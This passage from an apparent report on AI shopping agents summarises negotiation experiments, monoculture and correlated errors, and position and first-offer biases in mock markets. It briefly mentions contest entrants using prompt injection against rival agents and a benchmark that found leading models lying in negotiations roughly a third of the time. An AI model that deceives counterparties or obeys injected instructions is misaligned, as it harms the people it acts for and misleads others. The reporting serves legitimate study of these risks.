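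To settle this, researchers could give current agents and ordinary people the same shopping lists and budgets, then compare the prices paid and how well the purchases suited people. They should include the time people spent shopping, since saving time is a large part of agents' appeal. They should also examine the largest losses, not just the average, for the reason Chen and colleagues give.

#### Do agents share the causes?

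Only a few companies can afford to develop the most capable models, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Even rival models often share much of their training data. Deng and colleagues report that most agent developers rent access to another company's language model instead of training their own. If an attacker compromised one of these models, every agent that depended on it could be exposed.

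But agents that share a model won't necessarily make the same mistakes. They may use different instructions, search tools and records of past purchases, and language models' answers are somewhat random. Deng and colleagues themselves say that invented facts are often random and vary between agents, which is why some researchers have agents check each other's work. If that is right, many errors would average out across users. This variation offers less protection against attacks, because an attacker can look for a weakness that the agents share.

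Researchers could measure how often agents of different brands fail on the same purchases by giving them all an identical set. If each agent fails on about 1% of purchases, a correlation of 0.3 would probably show up within a few thousand purchases, but detecting one as small as the 0.01 in the insurance example would take a far larger test. The test should also compare brands that share a base model with brands that don't, since otherwise it cannot show whether shared failures come from the model or from purchases that are hard for any agent.

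#### Will anyone fix the problem in time?

This may be the hardest premise to judge, because it concerns what people will do once agents go wrong. Competition gives developers a strong reason to improve their agents. A consumer magazine could publish what each agent paid for the same 50 products, and customers would probably leave the worst agents. Developers can also reverse a faulty update as soon as they spot it.

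However, competition works best on things customers can see. A shopper can easily tell that an agent is slow or annoying, but not that it paid $2 too much. Quick, pleasant agents might therefore win customers even if they bargain badly. Sellers improve their agents too, and they can measure their profit on every sale. This selection pressure, which Hammond and colleagues describe, could widen buyers' losses.

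Good agents might also cost more. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who use small models on their own devices to bargain with large merchants that use powerful models in the cloud. Hammond and colleagues say access to AI is currently not much more unequal than access to other internet subscriptions. But some newer models give better answers when they use more computing power, so people who pay more may get better bargains. The best agents could then improve quickly while people with cheap ones kept losing money.

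Researchers could check this by testing every new version of the popular agents in the same way for a known flaw, such as telling the seller the user's budget. That would show how long the flaw lasts and whether it lasts longer in the cheaper versions. Data on users who switch agents would show whether customers respond to the results.

#### Do the losses reach other people?

Hammond and colleagues support this premise mainly with examples of older kinds of software, such as the German pricing programs and the trading programs that contributed to a brief stock market crash in 2010. They acknowledge that most research on unstable interactions between learning agents uses small, abstract games and simple AI systems. They also knew of no chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences lead to very different outcomes, among the most advanced models of early 2025.

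Faults are also easier to contain in shopping than in stock trading, because most shops post fixed prices, goods take time to arrive and customers can often return them. Overpayment alone only moves money from buyers to sellers, and agents still place so few orders that most markets could probably absorb even a serious fault. These objections are weaker for savings accounts, where money can move in seconds, and for products with little spare stock.

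The most useful evidence would come from people who do not use agents. If agents push up prices for everyone, those people should see prices rise more for products that agents often buy than for similar products that agents rarely buy, and this difference should appear only after agents start buying. For payment systems, researchers would need to check whether a surge of agent activity came before an outage or followed it, as agents retried their failed payments. Both checks would require many firms to pool their data.

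## Losses in bargaining between agents

Most of the evidence that agents get poor deals comes from experiments in which one AI agent sells and another buys. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is useful because it measures both plain errors and the losses of agents that follow their instructions but bargain badly.

The researchers collected list prices for 100 cars, houses and electronic goods, and drew 50 of these products at random for the main test. Shops rarely reveal what a product cost them, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated each wholesale cost. For a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995, it estimated a cost of $21,596.

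Nine models took part: five from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), two from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3 and R1), and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself. Each pairing negotiated over every product five times, with a different budget each time, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

For the Camry, the five budgets would be $32,394 (20% above the list price), the list price, $24,296 (halfway between list price and cost), the cost, and $17,277 (20% below cost). With the lowest budget, no price can suit both sides, so a sensible buyer agent walks away.

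The buyer agent knew the list price and its own budget, and had instructions to get the lowest price it could within that budget. The seller agent knew the list price and the cost, and had instructions to get the highest price it could above cost. They exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, stopping earlier if the buyer agent accepted or refused. The main measure was the discount, the gap between the list price and the agreed price as a share of the list price.

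OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and was among the hardest to bargain down as a seller, while GPT-3.5 did worst in both roles. But hard bargaining can lose sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but closed relatively few deals, which reduced its total profit.

### Four errors

The most obvious error is breaking a limit. An agent with $21,596 to spend on the Camry might still agree to pay $22,500. A seller agent breaks its limit when it sells the car for less than it cost. The table shows how often each model did this.

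| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Agents overspent only when their budget was one of the three set below the list price. Across those three budgets, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in nearly 20% of cases. Most sellers also sold below cost more often when the buyer had the lowest budget, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those cases.

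Models that bargained well did not always stay within budget. o3 went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues found that better bargainers made fewer errors overall, with a correlation of −0.67, but they calculated it from only six models. With so few, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about one time in seven. A hard spending cap in the payment system would stop an agent from paying over budget but would not prevent a bad deal below the cap.

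Some agents paid more than the list price, even though they had that information. For example, a customer might let her agent spend up to $32,394 on a Camry listed at $26,995. Early on, the seller agent asks how much she can afford, and her agent tells it. The seller agent then offers the car at $30,000, and her agent accepts because the price is within budget, so she pays $3,005 more than the list price. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models paid above list price at least occasionally when they had large budgets, and the other five models did not.

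These agents may not have been disobeying instructions when they revealed their budgets. The paper includes two versions of the buyer's instructions, and only the shorter one tells the agent to keep its budget private unless it has to reveal it. If the agents received the longer version, adding that sentence might have prevented some of these losses.

A negotiation is deadlocked when it reaches 30 rounds with neither a deal nor a refusal. For example, a buyer agent with a budget of $17,277 keeps asking for a better price after the seller agent has said it cannot go below $21,596. Deadlocks were most common when weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, were buying on low budgets. Nobody overpays, but the agents run up computing costs, and a customer who needs a car soon may not get one in time.

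The fourth error is settling early. When the budget was at or above the list price, agents tended to accept the first price below their budget, whereas agents with less money bargained harder. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points higher at the low end of the budget range than at the high end, a difference of about $54 on a $600 television. An agent that can see its owner's bank balance might therefore get worse prices if the owner has savings.

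That nine-point gap probably overstates how much the agents' behaviour changed. A buyer with $24,296 can afford the Camry only at a discount of at least 10%, so all her completed deals will have discounts that large, however badly her agent bargains. A fairer test would compare the budget at list price with the budget 20% above it, because both allow deals with smaller discounts.

### What a description gives away

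A customer could avoid revealing her budget by not giving her agent one, but the agent still needs to know something about her to choose well, and that information may reveal nearly as much.

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested this with agents that shopped for wireless headphones. Some buyer agents received one of six budgets between $50 and $500 and a strict order to keep it secret. Others received only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student with little money or a serious audiophile. The researchers assigned each of these customers one of the same six amounts as a maximum, but did not tell the buyer agent. After a buyer agent had talked to a seller agent for up to four turns, a third agent read the conversation and guessed the customer's maximum. The study included 720 conversations, 60 for each amount in each group.

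With a description, the guess rose by $1.00 on average for every extra dollar the customer would pay. The average guess was $88 for the student, whose maximum was $50, and $510 for the audiophile, whose maximum was $500. With a secret budget, the guess rose by only 21 cents per dollar, from $111 for the poorest customer to $222 for the richest. So Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that played every role, kept a number fairly private when it was clearly told to.

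The agent revealed its customer mainly through how it shopped. The student's agent asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to a $399.99 price. When the researchers removed every mention of the customer's job, hobbies and finances, the guess still rose by 93 cents per dollar. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, meaning that the agent behaves like the person it represents.

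However, the experiment only measured guesses, and no seller used them to charge more. It covered one product and one model, which may be unusually good at reading conversations that it wrote itself. The guesses also relied on the prices that the seller quoted. When the conversation contained no dollar amounts, the model still ranked the customers correctly, but its average guess for the audiophile rose to $1,390. This matters less in practice because a real seller knows its own prices.

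Alavi and Nozari conclude that better instructions cannot stop this leak, but their evidence does not establish this. They edited completed conversations, but did not try telling an agent to ask the same questions whatever the customer could afford. They may still be right that privacy and good service conflict, because an agent that hides its customer's tastes will find it harder to satisfy them.

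If sellers did act on such guesses, some customers would pay more even if their agents made no mistakes. But others might pay less. A seller that recognised a student, for example, might offer her a lower price to win the sale.

### Unequal agents

An agent can also stay within its budget, keep that budget secret, close the deal and still pay more than a better agent would have. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak ones. Using 39 cases in which all seven pairings below reached a deal, they compared the price buyers paid in each pairing with the price they paid when both agents ran on DeepSeek-R1.

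| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.9% |

(The paper gives 2.09% for Qwen2.5-7B as a buyer, but the average payments it reports imply 2.2%.)

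Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers took in 7% to 14% less. The paper describes the sellers' losses as lower profits, but these are changes in price, and profit falls by a much larger share. At the baseline discount, the Camry sells for about $25,350 and the seller makes about $3,750. A 7% lower price cuts that profit by nearly half, and a 14% lower price leaves only about $200. In the main test, sellers running on GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as those running on GPT-3.5.

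The seller's model affected prices far more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. On a $600 television, those changes come to about $16 and $89.

A shopper cannot fully make up for a seller's better agent by upgrading her own. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, upgrading from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 would save her about 3.1% of the list price. That is roughly $840 on the Camry, which might pay for the upgrade many times over, but only $19 on the television. If the dealer makes the same upgrade, even a shopper who already uses DeepSeek-R1 sees her discount fall from 17.35% to 6.11%, which costs her about $3,000 on the Camry.

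The experiment's design may explain some of this imbalance. The seller knew its cost, while the buyer had to guess how low the seller could go. The researchers also took the price from the seller's messages, so a deal closed when the buyer agreed to the seller's figure. In markets where buyers name the price, such as many auctions, the buyer's model might matter more.

Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family got better deals as both buyers and sellers, and across models, bargaining skill correlated closely with scores on a general knowledge test. If this pattern holds, people who pay for more capable models will probably get better prices, even if nobody designs those models to haggle.

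### A market with real goods

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had agents trade its employees' actual belongings, unlike the Camry, which nobody owned or paid for. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and each received a $100 budget. For a week, their agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

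Anthropic ran four copies of this market with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

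People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was $20.05. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Those gaps are much larger than the 1% to 2% that weak buyers lost in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, possibly because a broken bicycle has no list price, which leaves more to bargain over. The buyer's model mattered about as much as the seller's, which suggests that the lopsided result in the earlier experiment is not a general rule.

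The participants mostly did not seem to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. They rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The 17 to 11 split could easily be chance, but it leans towards Opus, and a sample of 28 would miss a real preference of that size about five times in six. However, these people saw the results of all four markets side by side, so an ordinary shopper, who sees one price from one agent, would be even less likely to notice a bad deal.

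The result also calls for caution because the participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company and traded with colleagues. Anthropic sells access to both models and benefits if the more advanced one gets better deals. The company also acknowledges that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder. Still, because of the random assignment, differences between the people or their belongings are unlikely to explain the gap.

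### From experiments to systematic loss

These results would amount to systematic loss only if agents sold to the public consistently left many users worse off. Several features of the experiments make that uncertain.

These tests used old models. GPT-3.5 was already out of date when Zhu and colleagues tested it, and even DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, nearly two years before Muse and ChatGPT Wallet. Newer models seem to make fewer obvious errors. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested five models on 111 negotiation tasks, over goods and services that ranged from used phones to whole businesses. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 closed a deal every time, in fewer than four rounds on average, and never proposed a price outside the acceptable range.

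Among the small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B ran out of time in 48.6% of the tasks and Qwen3-14B in 20.7%. Deadlock therefore seems to be a weakness of small models that the best ones have largely overcome. But the best models reached a deal in every task, which means that every task had a price both sides could accept. *AgenticPay* therefore cannot show whether newer agents would walk away from an impossible deal. Most of the overspending in Zhu and colleagues' experiment probably came when there was little or no room for agreement.

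Better models also won't remove the gap between agents, because not all customers will have the best one. The gap in Project Deal was between two models that Anthropic had released within a few months of each other. More capable agents may also find new ways to take money from weaker ones. *PieArena* (2026) claims in its subtitle that the best agents now negotiate at the level of MBA students, but it also classed three leading models as frequent liars, with rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent deceived about a rival bid could overpay without breaking any of its instructions.

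The researchers also deliberately put little effort into their agents' instructions, to see how the models behave by default, but a company selling a shopping agent would tune its instructions carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied the effects of such tuning by holding a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. It drew entrants from more than 40 countries and involved over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where several of the researchers work.

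Agents that expressed warmth through gratitude, positive language and questions reached more deals and got more value from them. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value, but they tended to have long conversations, which often ended without a deal. GPT-4o-mini lost sales through the same trade-off between claiming more value and closing deals. These findings are correlations, and a long conversation may fail because the two sides started far apart.

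Tuning could narrow or widen the gap between agents. Some entrants used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message so that the other agent would obey them. A merchant that negotiates thousands of times a day can test which wording works best, while most shoppers will use their agent's default instructions.

Customers' own instructions may matter less than which model their agent uses. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had started with higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed, so the question is open.

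Another limitation is that each buyer in Zhu and colleagues' experiment faced a single seller. A real shopper who dislikes one dealer's price for a Camry can try another dealer, and this competition should protect even a poor bargainer. In *AgenticPay*, however, all five models scored lower as buyers when they faced several sellers than when they faced one. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell only from 62.9 to 60.3, but Qwen3-14B's fell from 47.4 to 35.7. These scores combine the price with whether and how quickly the agents agreed, so they do not prove that buyers paid more, but they suggest that agents may make little use of rival offers.

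The estimate that weak buyers pay 1% to 2% more comes from only 39 cases and has no margin of error. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive houses must dominate the estimate. A small change in the price of one such house could affect it more than all the televisions in the sample combined.

The houses do not create the loss, and they may even make it look smaller. The average discount counts a television as heavily as a house, and on that measure GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B buyers paid a little over 3% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, while Qwen2.5-14B paid about 1% more. The 39 cases also leave out every negotiation in which any of the seven pairings failed, which probably removes many of the hardest bargains.

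Rankings of individual models are less trustworthy than the general pattern. Pollo and colleagues, in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, repeated a different negotiation test with more models and found the comparison between models ambiguous. A first-place result in one such test is therefore a poor reason to choose a shopping agent.

The price gaps above compare one agent with another, so they do not show that people lose money by using an agent at all. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that people adapted smoothly to the situation and to their opponent, while the models stuck to anchors, the figures around which a negotiator builds its offers. That rigidity could make agents predictable and so easier to exploit. But even a rigid agent could get a better price than a customer who would not have bargained.

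Overpayment only moves money from buyers to sellers, which may do some good if the seller is a struggling family business. But the gains and losses are unlikely to even out over time, because a car dealer can spread the cost of an excellent agent over thousands of sales, while a household may buy a car once in several years.

Both sides lose when a deal that would have suited them falls through, so some losses are not transfers from one side to the other. Even o3, the best bargainer in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. The employees whose agents ran on Haiku also made about two fewer deals each, so some of them presumably kept things that a colleague would gladly have bought.

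## Many buyers relying on the same few models

Whether bad bargains and wrong purchases repeat across thousands of users depends on how much their agents have in common.

If a base model tends to treat "good for games" as "big screen", every agent that runs on it may buy a large television with a sluggish picture. Agents from one company also start with the same standing instructions, called the default prompt. A line such as "prefer products with many reviews" would steer all of the company's customers away from new products. Even agents with different models and prompts may read the same product feed, a shop's file of prices, stock and ratings. If the feed lists a $900 television at $90, agents of every brand may order it.

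Rival models, which often share much of their training data, can also make similar choices. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on language models as shoppers, these models tend to reproduce average patterns from that data instead of the full range of people's tastes.

### One rule for everyone

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop. Computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out the theory in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, noisier judgements would, because it makes everyone fail together.

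Suppose three magazines test televisions for faults. Each magazine's test is right 85% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other two. A reader who follows the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Then a laboratory offers a test that is right 90% of the time. Each magazine becomes more accurate by adopting it. But once all three adopt it, they always print the same verdict, and the reader is right only 90% of the time.

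Much of this research concerns hiring, where two firms cannot fill a job with the same person. A shop can sell the same television to ten thousand people, so while stocks last, a customer gains from a more accurate agent however many others use it. The harm from sharing a model falls more on sellers and on whoever has to cover many losses at once, such as a card company. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also describes a study by Peng and Garg (2024) of markets that match people with places. The study found that monoculture can help applicants find a workable match but makes results especially variable for those at high risk. A small manufacturer might similarly win nearly every agent's order or almost none.

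### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. The researchers compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a ranking run by Stanford University, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

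Each Helm question had three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. On Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference than being from the same company. The researchers' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

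Better models can share fewer mistakes in total even if a larger proportion of their mistakes are the same. Suppose two older models both fail on 25 purchases in 100 and make the same mistake in 60% of those cases, which gives 15 shared mistakes. If two newer models both fail on only eight and make the same mistake in 74% of those cases, they share about six. The newer models would then do less damage, but switching to a rival brand would do less to help a customer avoid the remaining mistakes.

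A buyer who switches to another company's model might not get a different one. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. When the researchers had a model mark other models' answers, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A firm that has a second agent review its purchasing agent's orders could miss errors for the same reason.

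The 60% figure does not prove that shared training causes the agreement, because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Suppose that answer accounts for 75% of all mistakes and the other two account for 12.5% each. When two models with otherwise unrelated mistakes were both wrong, they would then choose the same answer about 59% of the time, close to the Helm average. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. It finds that measured excess agreement can virtually disappear, depending on how the analyst assumes independent models would behave and which models and questions are included.

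The cause hardly matters to a card company that has to refund customers, since the claims arrive together either way, but it matters more to anyone who wants to prevent them. If a confusing product page misleads every model, a clearer page will help much more than a wider choice of models.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers had agents forecast the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. Errors by agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. By the calculation used earlier for a million purchases, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million to about 1.5. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent. The nine extra agents brought no visible benefit,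 though the difference is within the margin of error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), summarising Kleinberg and Raghavan, describes the errors of institutions that use the same model as perfectly correlated. Language models' errors are less correlated than that, partly because their answers are somewhat random, but this randomness adds less variety than one might expect. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that models asked for book reviews wrote overwhelmingly positive ones, with a much narrower range of opinion than human reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, changing the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did not solve the problem.

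The correlation of 0.68 comes from a forecasting test in which every agent faced the same 50 questions. Shoppers want different products, and a model's mistake about televisions may have no bearing on heaters. The correlation across all purchases is probably much lower, so insurance calculations should not use 0.68 directly. The correlation would be highest when many agents look for the same product on the same page, as on Black Friday. But even a correlation of 0.01 made insurance expensive in the earlier example.

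Sellers may have more to lose than buyers from this kind of agreement. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. If all the firms had used one model, it would have been 75%, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. Some of this agreement is justified because some applicants suit the job better. But if many models wrongly ranked a shop low, few other agents would be left to buy from it.

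### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested AI shopping directly by building a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products from one of eight categories, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how much each affected the choice. The main tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nearly 4,000 pages for each model.

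The agents often kept buying a few favourites and never chose certain other products. The favourites differed between models, and replacing a model with its successor could change them drastically.

Concentrated demand can be justified. If one toothpaste is cheaper and better than the rest, every agent should buy it. Position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears in a list or on a page, is harder to defend because an item's position does not affect its quality.

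Besbes and colleagues estimated this bias with a logit model, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities. Each position gets a score, made up of one number for its row and one for its column. The probability that the agent chooses a position is

e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all eight positions).

If all eight products are identical and a model has no position bias, each product gets 12.5% of the orders. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score and the first column adds 1.122, so the top-left product scores 2.167. Its share of the orders is e^2.167 (about 8.7) divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores for all eight positions (about 23.4), or 37%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 but the first column subtracts 0.297, and the top-left product gets only 11.5%.

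| Position | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 37.4% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 12.4% | 27.0% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 12.2% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 13.1% | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 4.4% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 4.2% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
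| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.3% | 4.5% | 12.1% |

Suppose agents place 10,000 orders a month from this page and all of them run on GPT-4.1. The seller in the top-left position gets about 3,740. If the company behind the agents makes Claude Sonnet 4 the default, that seller's orders fall to about 1,150, while those of the seller to its right rise from about 1,240 to about 2,700, even though neither has changed its product or price. If only half the agents switch, the first seller still loses about a third of its orders. A small firm that has hired staff and bought stock to fill 3,740 orders a month might not survive the change.

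Buyers lose nothing in this example because the products are identical, but they do lose when a better offer is in a worse position. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row increased a product's chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. If that holds for large price gaps, a GPT-4.1 agent would be as likely to buy a $25 lamp in the top row as an otherwise identical $13 lamp directly below it, and its users would systematically overpay. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, being in the top row offset a price increase of only about 17%.

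Each label shifted all three models' choices in the same direction. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label, which marks the shop's own recommendation, raised the rate to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. A shop that gave "Overall Pick" to a bad product could therefore mislead customers of all three at once, and choosing a different brand of agent would offer them little protection.

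Better instructions helped with some of these habits. When the researchers told agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents gave much more weight to price and less to "Overall Pick". Telling them only to ignore position had little effect. Position bias also persisted when the agents read a plain text list instead of a web page, but Claude Sonnet 4 switched from favouring the middle columns of the page to favouring the first item in the list.

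These three models are old by late 2026. Besbes and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and they still report that choices and position effects differ between models and that there is a risk of demand concentrating on a few sellers. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 audit of AI shoppers, also found a strong primacy bias, a tendency to favour whatever comes first.

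A September 2026 test of current models gives a better idea of how often rival models make the same choice. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) asked seven AI systems, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Astra, for recommendations in 161 categories, using six different phrasings. All seven had the same favourite in 28 categories, or 17%, but the strength of the preference varied. For example, every system favoured Policygenius for life insurance, but four put it first every time, while Muse did so in only a third of its answers.

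The note-taking program Notion appeared in 41 of the 42 answers about software for sharing a team's knowledge, but never as the first choice. A person reading those answers might still pick Notion, but an agent that buys its first choice would not.

The systems also tended to favour their own makers' products. Latent Space reported that Anthropic's models favoured Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while OpenAI's models favoured Codex, OpenAI's competing tool. This bias makes the systems differ, but it could still cost all of one company's customers money.

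The test covered recommendations, not purchases, and the seven AI systems may agree because one product is the best. Still, they did not all have the same favourite in 133 of the 161 categories, which suggests that using different brands of AI system adds some variety.

### A market with agents on both sides

In ACES, an agent reads a page but can't question the seller. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which buyer agents could search for businesses, question their seller agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, invented customers and businesses for two markets, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

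Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers measured the result with

U = V × F − P,

where U is the customer's utility, or net benefit, V is what a satisfactory order is worth to her, and P is the price. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set V at twice the average price of the items.

For example, suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the average price is $11, the right meal is worth $22 to her. If her agent finds it for $10, her utility is $12. If the agent orders the same dish for $8 from a restaurant without live music, her utility is −$8, because a meal that meets only some of her requirements counts as worthless. This rule is harsh, since most people would still get some value from the meal. Consumer welfare, the study's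 main measure, is the sum of all customers' utilities.

When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. They could ask the three businesses what they offered and choose well. In a more realistic search, agents wrote their own queries and received lists of ten businesses. The commercial models still did better than a rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right items without checking for features such as live music, but they did no better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement.

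When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that did not improve its outcomes.

A person choosing among 100 restaurants may also choose badly, but an agent should be able to compare 100 menus in seconds. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own market design partly causes the problem. Agents that talk to many unsuitable businesses have more text to process and are more likely to receive a poor offer early.

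An early offer matters because of first-proposal bias, the tendency to accept the first offer without waiting for better ones. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. The researchers estimate that this gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of about 4.5 to one.

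These rates alone do not measure how much customers lose. If three offers are equally good, taking the first saves time and costs nothing. But a customer loses $2 if the agent accepts an $11 offer from a restaurant that answers in one second when another restaurant would have offered $9 two seconds later. If most agents take the first offer, the slower restaurant has more reason to buy faster software than to lower its prices.

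Every model in the study had this bias, so switching between them would not have removed it. It may be easy to fix, however, because developers could have agents wait for several offers before accepting one. The bias may therefore come as much from the design of the agents as from the models.

Position in the search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose them about equally often. In ACES, by contrast, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top-left product. The results may differ because three names in a list are easier to compare than eight products on a page, and because the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* could ask questions before buying. A bias measured in one shop may therefore not appear in another, even with the same model.

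### When one sales text works on many agents

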